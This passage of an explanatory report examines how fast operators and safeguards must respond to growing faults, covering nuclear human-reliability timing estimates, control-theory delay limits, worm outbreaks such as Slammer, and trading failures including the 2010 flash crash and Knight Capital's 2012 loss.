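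Nuclear regulators also limit how soon a plant's designers may rely on operators. German nuclear standards require automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without needing the operators' help. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, has set waiting times that depend on the type of event, with extra time for the actions themselves. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case must not depend on it. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX, by contrast, depended on pilots responding quickly.

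A fixed waiting time is cruder than a probability, but it does not require data on how fast each crew works. It is still an assumption about people and can be wrong. If the waterworks had a 30-minute rule, its engineers could assume that the operator would start to act at 10:30, take 2 minutes to enter the command and wait 5 minutes for the valve to close. The valve would then close at 10:37, three minutes before the bad water reached the mains, so the design would pass. But the night operator did not decide to act until 10:38, and the valve closed five minutes too late.

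### Where the times come from

Analysts usually calculate the time available from the physics of the plant, for example by working out how quickly a tank will empty or simulating how a reactor heats up. According to Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, analysts estimate the time required from walk-throughs, training records and interviews with experienced operators. They typically reduce this information to a single figure, such as the average or a time that 95 percent of crews would meet. Jefferson and colleagues warn that a single figure can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions.

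The NRC gives an example that shows how much this matters. The median crew needs 20 minutes, and 95 percent of crews finish within 24. The median time available is 30 minutes, with a 95th percentile of 35. The NRC kept a lognormal distribution for the time required and changed only the distribution of the time available:

| Time available | Chance of being late (Pt) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |
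| Lognormal | 0.29% |
| Gamma | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |

The highest result is about 190 times the lowest, although the typical crew has about 10 minutes to spare in every case. Gamma and Weibull distributions are also commonly used to describe durations. The NRC says it has too little information to recommend a particular distribution for the time available, so it advises analysts to try several. Chang suggests using fixed values until better guidance exists. This is practical, but it gives by far the most optimistic answer in the NRC's example, and the NRC warns that fixed values underestimate Pt.

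How much the time required varies is also uncertain. If analysts have only one figure, they can assume that the 95th percentile is 1.585 times the median, a default based on experiments in simulated control rooms. *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for finding risky sequences of control-room tasks, uses the same ratio. But Chang reports that the spread is larger for actions that take less than about 20 minutes, and that the ratio in the experiments could reach six.

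Suppose the median crew needs 10 minutes to respond and 20 minutes are available. Under a lognormal distribution, the chance of being late is 0.7 percent with the default ratio, 5 percent with a ratio of two, and 26 percent with a ratio of six. The default may therefore be badly misleading for quick actions, where crews have the least time to recover from a slow start.

IDHEAS-ECA defines the time required as the time people need if they make no mistakes. But Chang notes that the experiments behind the recorded times include crews who made mistakes, such as starting with the wrong procedure and later switching to the right one. If analysts use these times for Pt and then add Pc, they may count some mistakes twice, which would make the combined estimate too high. A spread that is too narrow would usually make the estimate too low, but the two errors may not cancel out.

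Simulators also show only how people perform under the simulated conditions. Data on work outside the control room are scarce, and staffing can greatly change how long that work takes. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra), a draft of the database behind IDHEAS-ECA, cites field studies of crews at low-hazard building fires. Crews of two took about 23 minutes to complete the essential tasks, while crews of four took about 16.

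The draft also describes an experiment in which three nuclear operators ran either one reactor process or, with the help of automation, two. When they ran two, their performance score fell from 82.5 to 75.5 out of 100 in easy scenarios. In difficult scenarios it fell from 66.2 to 45.7, which the experimenters considered unacceptable. A company that tested only easy faults could wrongly conclude that reduced staffing was safe. The NRC released the final version of the database in January 2025.

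Where data are missing, analysts rely on judgement, which can be unreliable. In the gas-leak analysis, one analyst estimated that the escape would take 12 to 52 seconds, another 10 to 44, and the third 17 to 31. Under Franklin and colleagues' formula, the first range alone gives a Pt of about 1 in 400, the second gives about 1 in 19,000, and the third makes a late escape practically impossible. Combining the widest limits was a sensible precaution, but all three analysts could have overlooked the same thing. They also assumed that the worker would see a white cloud within 10 seconds, but after a uranium hexafluoride release killed a worker in Oklahoma in 1986, investigators noted a possible delay in identifying the leak.

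Structured discussions can make expert judgement more careful. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in which six specialists discussed good practices and cautions for estimating the time required and the time available. The organisers did not ask them for numbers. Idaho National Laboratory instead uses software that simulates operators working through written procedures and predicts how their times will vary. Its developers calibrate the software with data from real people in simulators, so its predictions for new procedures still depend on those data.

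New kinds of plant have even less data. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, found only eight studies from 2020 to 2025 that quantified human error in microreactors, which are very small and often highly automated. Only one used a formal method for analysing human reliability, and in a simplified form. They then tested how missing data would affect estimates of Pc, using invented data structured like the NRC's. In their three test cases, the high estimate was 1.9 to 3.6 times the low one. They found that this ratio could reach 5 to 10 when fewer than three data points supported an important condition. These results are preliminary and come from a simplified model, which gives no estimate for conditions that the analysts didn't think to include.

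Checking the predictions is also difficult. If Pt is 0.3 percent, a plant would need hundreds of similar emergencies before anyone could expect one late response. In 2019 the NRC had six analysts calculate error probabilities with the IDHEAS-ECA software, but the agency says this did not verify or validate the method, because the analysts skipped the steps in which they would have studied the situation themselves. According to Franklin and colleagues, NRC staff who have used the method report that different analysts now reach more similar answers. That makes regulation more consistent, but the answers could still be wrong if the analysts share a mistaken assumption.

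## What happens when the correction comes too late?

Closing the waterworks valve was a single action that was either in time or too late, but many systems need constant correction. A driver keeps a car in its lane with many small movements of the wheel, each responding to a position the car has already left. According to control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such corrections, there is a limit to how old the information can be. Past that limit, corrections stop working and can make the problem worse.

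### How old can the information be?

Suppose something has drifted a distance x from where it should be, and the drift feeds on itself, growing at a rate λ (lambda). If λ is 0.1 per minute, the drift grows by about 10 percent a minute and doubles every 0.69/λ, or 6.9 minutes. An operator pushes back in proportion to the drift, with strength k, but sees it as it was a time τ (tau) ago:

rate of change of x = λ × (x now) − k × (x a time τ ago)

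The delay τ covers the same steps as the response latency, from a change in the system to the effect of the correction.

The correction must be stronger than the growth, so k must be greater than λ. But a strong correction based on an old reading overshoots. If x is slowly shrinking, the old reading is larger than the present value by about τ times the speed of shrinking. Putting that into the equation and rearranging gives:

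(1 − kτ) × rate of change of x = −(k − λ) × x

For a positive x to shrink, its rate of change must be negative. The right-hand side is already negative, because k is greater than λ, so 1 − kτ has to be positive. That means k must be less than 1/τ. The operator therefore needs a k between λ and 1/τ, and there is one only if λ is less than 1/τ, or:

λτ < 1

This derivation is approximate because it assumes that x changes slowly. The exact solution allows k to go somewhat above 1/τ when the delay is short, but it gives the same limit on λτ. The correction must therefore take effect within about 1.44 doubling times. In that time, uncorrected drift would grow to about 2.7 times the size the operator saw.

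In an imaginary chemical vessel, extra heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more heat. Any deviation above or below the target temperature grows at a rate of 0.1 per minute, so the longest workable delay is 10 minutes. The vessel starts 0.1 degrees too hot. Each minute, the operator applies enough cooling to remove 15 percent of the deviation shown on the thermometer.

With a delay of 5 minutes, λτ is 0.5. The deviation peaks at 0.17 degrees after about 6 minutes and returns to zero after 23. It then overshoots, reaching 0.03 degrees too cold after about 30 minutes, and shrinks towards zero.

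With a delay of 15 minutes, λτ is 1.5, and the same operator following the same rule lets the vessel get 1.2 degrees too hot after 40 minutes. Cooling based on those old readings continues after the temperature starts to fall, and an hour later the vessel is about 20 degrees too cold. Each swing is roughly 18 times as large as the last. A gentler correction of 10.5 percent a minute would avoid the swings, but the vessel would keep getting hotter, and no other value of k would keep the temperature stable either.

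### Can a cleverer correction get round the limit?

The operator in the example reacts only to the size of the old reading. A better controller could also use its trend, or combine the reading with a model of the vessel and a record of recent cooling to work out the current temperature. In theory, such a controller can stabilise the vessel even when λτ is above 1, but doing so makes it fragile.

Engineers measure the fragility with *peak sensitivity*. Sensitivity compares a disturbance under control with the same disturbance left uncontrolled, for slow and fast disturbances alike, and the peak is the worst case. A peak of 3 means that the controller makes some disturbances three times larger. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lectures at Lund University, gives a lower bound that no controller of this kind can beat:

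peak sensitivity ≥ e^(λτ)

The same bound limits how wrong the controller's model can be. Åström's condition for remaining stable despite model error implies that the largest error a controller is guaranteed to tolerate is at most a fraction e^(−λτ) of the true response.

| λτ | Lowest possible peak sensitivity | Largest model error it can be sure to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.4 | 72% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 37% |
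| 2 | 7.4 | 14% |
| 3 | 20 | 5% |

People rarely know a failing system to within 5 percent, so the theoretical way out has little practical use. Engineers stay well below the limit. Åström recommends keeping λτ below 0.33. *Performance Limitations in SISO Systems*, a set of course slides, gives two rules of thumb, one for delays and one for unstable systems, that together require λτ to be below 0.5.

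A stick of length L balanced on the hand falls at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. Åström's rule implies that a person with a nerve delay of 0.07 seconds can comfortably balance a stick longer than about half a metre. A camera-guided machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance one as short as 4 centimetres.

In *Respect the Unstable* (2003), first given as a lecture in 1989, Honeywell engineer Gunter Stein explained how instability makes control harder. He compared a control designer to someone digging a ditch. Making a system less sensitive to slow disturbances makes it more sensitive to faster ones, just as digging a hole leaves a mound elsewhere. On a suitable scale, the holes and mounds cancel out if the system is stable, but an unstable system always has more mound than hole, and the excess grows with λ. The designer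 also has to fit the mound into the range of speeds at which the hardware behaves predictably.

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, if its nose moved away from level, the error would grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Its hardware responded predictably only up to about 40 per second, less than seven times the growth rate, and Stein recommends at least ten times. Military rules called for a stability margin of 45 degrees, which measures how much extra lag the controls can tolerate. Several design teams tried to meet that requirement, but Stein calculated that about 35 degrees was the most any design could achieve. The aircraft flew under an exemption and completed 374 test flights without an incident.

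### When the correction feeds the swing

A late correction can also cause trouble in a system that would not get worse by itself. For example, the water in a shower might take 10 seconds to travel from the tap to the bather. If nobody touches the tap, the temperature stays the same, so λ is zero. The bather finds the water too cold and keeps turning the tap towards hot. By the time the water feels right, the pipe holds 10 seconds' worth of hotter water. The bather then turns the tap back towards cold, again for too long.

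The swings grow if kτ is more than π/2, or about 1.57. Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) gives the same figure, divided by the delay, as a rough ceiling on how fast any control loop can act. In the shower, the swings grow if each second's turn of the tap changes the temperature by more than 16 percent of the error the bather feels. Supply chains can oscillate for a similar reason.

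The bather can solve the problem by turning the tap more gently, but this approach may not work for the operator of the overheating vessel, because the temperature can rise faster than a gentle correction lowers it. Unstable systems are dangerous partly because they need a correction that is both strong and prompt.

Equipment can add to the delay when people make large corrections. The Saab Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter aircraft, crashed on landing during an early test flight in 1989. Stein reports that its control surfaces could move only so fast, so they kept up with small commands but lagged behind large ones, and the lag produced growing oscillations. Saab redesigned the control program, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993. The next redesign succeeded. Tests using only small commands would have missed the problem.

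### When the push is too weak

Stein also stresses that every correction has a maximum strength. If the vessel's cooling can remove at most 0.5 degrees a minute, it can never reverse a deviation of more than 5 degrees, because the deviation grows faster than that. With a 5-minute delay, the operator has to respond by the time the reading reaches about 3 degrees, because the deviation will reach 5 degrees before the cooling takes effect.

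Stein saw the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant as a failure of this kind. In the reactor, more steam strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. At full power other effects outweighed this, but at low power the reactor was unstable. Written rules forbade running it for long below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident, the operators were running it at about 200 megawatts for a test. When the power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted all the control rods available to it at full speed. Stein called this "too little control authority, applied too slowly". The power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated level.

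Stein estimated that the power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second in the final seconds, doubling in less than half a second. A ten-foot broomstick falls about as fast, and people can balance one, so the growth rate alone didn't make control impossible. The control rods were too slow and too few, and the operators had earlier switched off automatic shutdown circuits that Stein believed would have acted in time. His account leaves out that inserting the rods could at first strengthen the reaction, a design flaw that international investigators emphasised in 1992.

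If engineers cannot make the correction faster, they can sometimes slow the disturbance down. *Performance Limitations in SISO Systems* describes a plant that neutralises a strong acid with a strong base. In a single 10-cubic-metre tank, a change in the acid flow would require a response within 0.4 milliseconds, but the acidity sensor takes 10 seconds. A single tank would have to hold 250,000 cubic metres to smooth out the change enough. Three tanks in a row would need only about 41 cubic metres in total, because each tank smooths out the variation that remains after the one before it.

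### The fastest instability a person can hold

*A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (1966), by the American engineers Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, describes a test of people based on the delay limit. The participant watches a marker on a screen and moves a stick to keep it in the centre. A computer makes the marker unstable, so that any distance from the centre grows at a rate λ. The task starts out easy, but the computer keeps raising λ until the participant loses control. The score is the value of λ at that moment.

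Participants in this task have to keep correcting, so a lapse of attention shows up at once. Ordinary reaction tests can miss such a lapse because people respond to one signal and then wait for the next. Researchers have since used the task to measure the effects of alcohol and other drugs.

Practised participants typically lose control when λ is between 4 and 7 per second, so the error doubles every 0.10 to 0.17 seconds. If λτ is close to 1 at that moment, their delay is about 0.14 to 0.25 seconds. That is roughly the range of the fastest simple reactions, which makes sense because the participants have almost nothing to work out.

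Like other laboratory results, these scores are too optimistic for a control room, especially because participants need to concentrate only briefly. An operator who takes longer to respond can control only an instability that grows much more slowly. The first correction on the Ethiopian Airlines flight came about 12 seconds after the fault began to move the stabilizer. With that delay, a pilot could control an error only if it took more than about 8 seconds to double. The waterworks operator's daytime delay of 32 minutes would require a doubling time of more than 22 minutes.

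### Faults that copy themselves

Some faults grow by copying themselves. A computer *worm* is a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help, and each infected machine can infect others. The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

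At that rate, a worm starting from a single machine would reach 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted at least that many infected machines. Slammer was spreading at full speed after about three minutes. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

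People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which reduced the load on the networks. But even the earliest blocking began most of an hour after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Microsoft had released a fix months earlier that could have prevented the infections.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), worked out how fast a response to a worm would have to be. They simulated worms like Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001, and assumed that every machine on the internet took part in the defence. Their reaction time covered detecting the worm, telling everyone and starting to block it. They compared blocking all traffic from machines known to be infected with recognising and blocking the worm itself.

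| Speed of worm | Blocking infected machines | Blocking the worm itself |
|---|---|---|
| Like Code Red | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 times faster | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 100 times faster | not stated | 2 minutes |

Responding within the times in the first row keeps infections to about 1 percent of vulnerable machines after a day, and responding within those in the second row keeps them to 10 percent. Slammer spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red, so the last row describes a real case.

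The 20-minute figure is another example of the delay limit, λτ = 1. In the simulation, an infected machine took about 20 minutes on average to infect its first victim, so the infection rate λ was about one per 20 minutes, and λτ was 1 when the reaction time τ was 20 minutes. If the defence isolates each infected machine within 20 minutes, the average machine infects fewer than one other and the outbreak dies out. Blocking the worm itself, instead of isolating machines, allows more time because one discovery protects everyone. The simulated worm spread faster than the real Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, so the limits for Code Red would have been longer.

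Moore and colleagues also made the more realistic assumption that only the 100 largest networks would block the worm, which left 0.3 percent of routes open. A worm ten times faster than Code Red would then infect at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines, however quickly those networks reacted. They concluded that defences would have to act automatically and within minutes, whereas most administrators had taken 16 days to fix their machines after Code Red.

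In most intrusions today, a human attacker, often using automated tools, works through one organisation's network. The security company CrowdStrike measures *breakout time*, the time an attacker takes after first gaining access to reach another machine on the network. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal groups at 48 minutes in 2024, with the fastest at 51 seconds. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gave an average of 29 minutes for 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. A security team that reliably needs 40 minutes to stop an intruder would have been fast enough against the average attacker in 2024 but too slow in 2025.

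These figures cover only the intrusions CrowdStrike saw, and the company markets its products as speeding up response. Breakout is an early step, so a team that fails to stop it in time may still prevent the worst harm. But many victims take far longer than 40 minutes even to notice an intrusion. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that attackers in the cases it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days, far longer than they needed to break out.

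### Failures that do not keep growing

The delay limit applies to a problem that keeps growing while somebody keeps correcting it. Many failures happen in one step, such as sending an email to the wrong person or deleting a file with no backup. These have no growth rate, so the outcome depends on whether anybody can act before the step or undo it afterwards. The MCAS fault on the Boeing 737 MAX did not double either, because MCAS moved the stabilizer at a steady speed, although the pilots' difficulties could grow each time it activated.

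Growth that starts by doubling slows well before it reaches its ceiling. In the standard model of a worm, the infected share of machines, i, grows at a rate of λ × i × (1 − i). When i is tiny, this is ordinary doubling, but when half the machines are infected, growth per infected machine has halved, because half of all attempts reach machines that already have the worm. Slammer slowed even sooner than in the model because it ran out of network capacity. A ceiling limits the total loss, but it doesn't help a late response, because by the time growth stops there may be nothing left to save.

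The growth rate can also change while the system is running. The X-29 was slightly unstable above the speed of sound and highly unstable below it. Chernobyl's reactor was stable at full power, so measurements at that power would not have shown its operators how fast the reaction could rise out of control at 200 megawatts. Stein could estimate that rate only from the traces the accident left.

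## How much harm can trading systems do before anyone stops them?

Stock markets have unusually good records of fast failures. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that computer programs handled 92 percent of US stock trading in 2019. Researchers can buy data that time each trade to the millisecond or better. Some of the price jumps in these records were over before anyone could react, while the flash crash of May 2010 took minutes. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program.

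### Price jumps too fast for people

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; final version in *Scientific Reports*, 2013) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. A crash was a fall of more than 0.8 percent in less than 1.5 seconds, during which the price dropped at least ten times without rising. A spike was a rise of the same size and speed, with at least ten increases and no drops.

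Shorter jumps were far more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The sizes of jumps that lasted more than a second followed a power law, a common pattern in market data in which moves of twice the size are always rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950.

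Johnson and colleagues noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate. They concluded that below roughly that timescale, people drop out of the market and programs trade with each other. In *Brave new world*, a review for the UK government, Johnson and Zhao wrote that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle halt a crash lasting a few seconds, but not one lasting less than a second. People can react to a single expected signal in about 0.2 seconds, but a trader would first have to recognise that the price movement was abnormal.

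Their mathematical model suggests why programs might cause more jumps. Each trader looks at the last m price movements and picks one of 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Programs that act within milliseconds have to be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so 160 traders would average ten to a strategy, and many would sell at the same moment. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and little crowding. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings about twice as large in the uncrowded market, but four times as large in the crowded one.

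The model fits the data, but other explanations might too. The price records do not identify the traders, so the match with a chess player's reaction time could be a coincidence.

### Do programs cause the jumps?

A University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), said the team had ruled out regulations and mistaken trades as causes. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) had already argued that regulation was the main cause.

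US shares trade on many exchanges. The rules require a trader to take the best price on every exchange before accepting a worse one, but they don't protect any other prices. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50. The next buyers on A offer $49.50 and then $49, while B has plenty of buyers at $49.99. A trader with 1,000 shares to sell can use an intermarket sweep order to send 100 to B and the other 900 to A. After the first 100 sell on A, the other 800 can sell there for as little as $49, an instant drop of 2 percent, even though buyers on B would have paid $49.99.

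Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 jumps from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010. Sweep orders started 68 percent of them. In another 5 percent, an exchange passed on part of an ordinary order and filled the rest at its own worse prices. The remaining 27.5 percent could not be classified. This is good evidence of which types of order were involved, but not of how many jumps would have happened under different rules. Golub and colleagues also suspected high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within milliseconds, because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders.

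*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found 5,529 price jumps in the shares of large US companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 percent of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least half a percent. A large order can use up all the nearby offers within milliseconds even if a person sent it, which weakens the argument that the speed of these jumps points to automated trading. However, the study's data recorded times only to the nearest second.

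Henrichs and colleagues repeated the analysis with much finer timings for 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 2021. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen just before a jump, and the biggest price moves involved relatively few shares. They concluded that many jumps probably happen when traders cancel orders, briefly leaving too few for others to trade against. Any trader can cancel an order, so they argued that jumps can happen without programs reacting to each other. But they did not have the full list of orders or know who had placed them.

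Studies that distinguish types of trader have mixed results. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, studied jumps in British shares from January 2014 to June 2015 and found that the firms driving them appeared to be mainly brokers trading for clients, though these brokers may use similar technology to high-frequency traders. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders start the jumps, but found that these traders make them worse. They also warn that the results depend on how researchers define a jump. Overall, the evidence suggests that jumps usually start when large orders meet a shortage of buyers or sellers. Nobody can intervene during a jump that lasts half a second, whatever its cause.

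### How much do the jumps cost?

Price records show how far a price moved but not who lost money. In Golub and colleagues' sample, the average jump was 2.45 percent, lasted 0.4 seconds and involved about 14,350 shares. If the price fell by that much from $50 and every share sold at the lowest price, the sellers would lose about $17,600 to the buyers.

The effects outlast the jump. Golub and colleagues found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices averaged 0.24 percent of the share price in the minute before a jump and 0.58 percent in the minute after, which made trading more expensive. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of prices had almost recovered after one trade, while about 30 percent recovered less than a fifth of the move over all the trades the study tracked. But a price may stay down for a good reason, so incomplete recovery doesn't measure harm either.

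Johnson and colleagues noticed that the ten stocks with the most jumps all belonged to financial companies. They compared the jumps to tiny cracks in an aircraft that can precede a larger break. But bank shares were unusually volatile during the financial crisis, which could explain the jumps even if they did not lead to anything larger. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) notes that each jump directly affects only one stock. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*, found that small groups of stocks that crash together are mostly thinly traded, while large simultaneous crashes centre on big, heavily traded companies. The number of small jumps may therefore be a poor measure of the risk of a market-wide crash.

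### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 900 points in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss in the next 15. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, traced the crash to a mutual fund that had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index.

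The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It started at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts for about nine minutes, then sold aggressively for about three. For the next minute and a half, they mostly traded contracts back and forth with each other.

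This trading made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared. The designers had assumed that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales, which was not true that afternoon.

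In the last part of the fall, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to US Senate testimony from CME Group, which runs the market for E-minis (Duffy, 2010). CME Group said the last 6 points took 5 milliseconds. They came from *stop orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next one.

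At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing supports this, but CME was defending its own safeguard, and the price might have turned anyway. A person could hardly have paused trading at that moment, because the stop orders took only 5 milliseconds.

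The fund's program did its harm more slowly, and its staff had more than 13 minutes to stop it before the pause. Pressing a button would have taken a second or two, but they would first have had to realise that their own order was adding to the fall in an already volatile market. The program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, by which time prices were rising.

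Nanex, the company that supplied Johnson and colleagues' data, disputes the official explanation. It found that the program had waited for buyers instead of forcing the price down, and that it made most of its sales after the low point. FOW's figures fit the second claim, since the fund had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But selling those 35,000 could still have done harm, especially when there were few buyers.

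Some individual shares lost almost all their value during the crash, and others rose more than a thousandfold, as Braun and colleagues recount. Some orders had matched *stub quotes*, offers that traders place far from the real price and never expect anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled some of the trades, which undid part of the damage, but traders could not be sure during the crash which trades would stand. CME Group recommended banning stub quotes and setting fixed rules in advance for cancelling trades.

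### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one incomplete software installation led to the firm's loss on 1 August 2012.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the code that tracked how much of the order had been filled to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

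In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders without registering that it had already filled the original ones.

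Knight could have found the problem before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the open, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

SMARS then turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. By then, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

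Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. But the account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Nobody used the 97 emails to identify the fault.

While SMARS kept trading, the technology staff looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so more orders now triggered it and the losses grew faster. The fault was that one other server had not received the new code. Removing the code would have been sensible if the code itself had been to blame.

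The staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market to stop the fault before they understood it, but the SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do this. They may also have been reluctant to disconnect it before they knew what was wrong, because that would have interrupted service to customers. Knight's response latency was therefore long mainly because the staff were trying to diagnose the problem, and faster reflexes would have made almost no difference.

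How long Knight had to prevent the loss depends heavily on which event counts as the start of the fault. It had up to five days counting from the installation error, and an hour and a half counting from the first email. Once the market opened, it had perhaps a minute before the losses reached millions of dollars.

### Limits on orders and kill switches

A *pre-trade limit* is a check that a program makes on each order before sending it to an exchange. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring such limits. A broker must set a maximum amount of money it can put at risk, and its systems must block any order that would exceed that maximum. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders with implausible prices or sizes.

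Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, so its checks missed the bad orders that SMARS was producing. Comparing the orders that entered SMARS with those that left it could have caught the fault, because 212 orders had become millions. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second.

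People can also weaken a limit by overriding it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems immediately blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but it showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down, and the trader could dismiss it without reading them all. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

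A *kill switch* disconnects a program, or a whole firm, from the market. If a person has to press it, the firm needs a rule for when to do so, such as when an unexplained position passes a set size. Otherwise staff may spend the available time on diagnosis, as Knight's did. A program can also trigger the switch. One of Knight's trading groups automatically shut down some strategies when their losses grew too large, but SMARS had no such safeguard. An automatic switch can interrupt good trading after a false alarm, and any kill switch leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold.

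### Price bands, halts and delays

Exchanges have their own safeguards, which also protect against firms whose internal checks have failed. A *price band* sets how far a price can move before the exchange intervenes. At the time of the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange switched a stock from automatic trading to a manual auction if its price moved too far, usually by 1 to 5 percent. Automatic trading stopped for a fraction of a second to a minute or two while a specialist trader looked for more buyers or sellers.

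Since 2013 US exchanges have used a common system called limit up-limit down. It blocks trades outside a price band, which for most large companies extends 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the best price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. An error that corrects itself quickly need not cause a halt, and if a longer one does, the halt gives people time to investigate.

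A *trading halt*, or circuit breaker, stops trading for a set time. The first US halts for individual stocks after the flash crash lasted five minutes and began when a stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). They applied on every exchange at once. If only one exchange stopped, traders could send orders to another, where there might be even fewer buyers.

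CME uses much shorter pauses. Its system monitors how far and how fast a price moves and whether new orders are replacing filled ones. Topstep Brokerage, a futures broker, says the resulting pauses usually last 2 to 10 seconds. Traders can submit new prices in that time, but it is too short for a firm like Knight to find a software fault.

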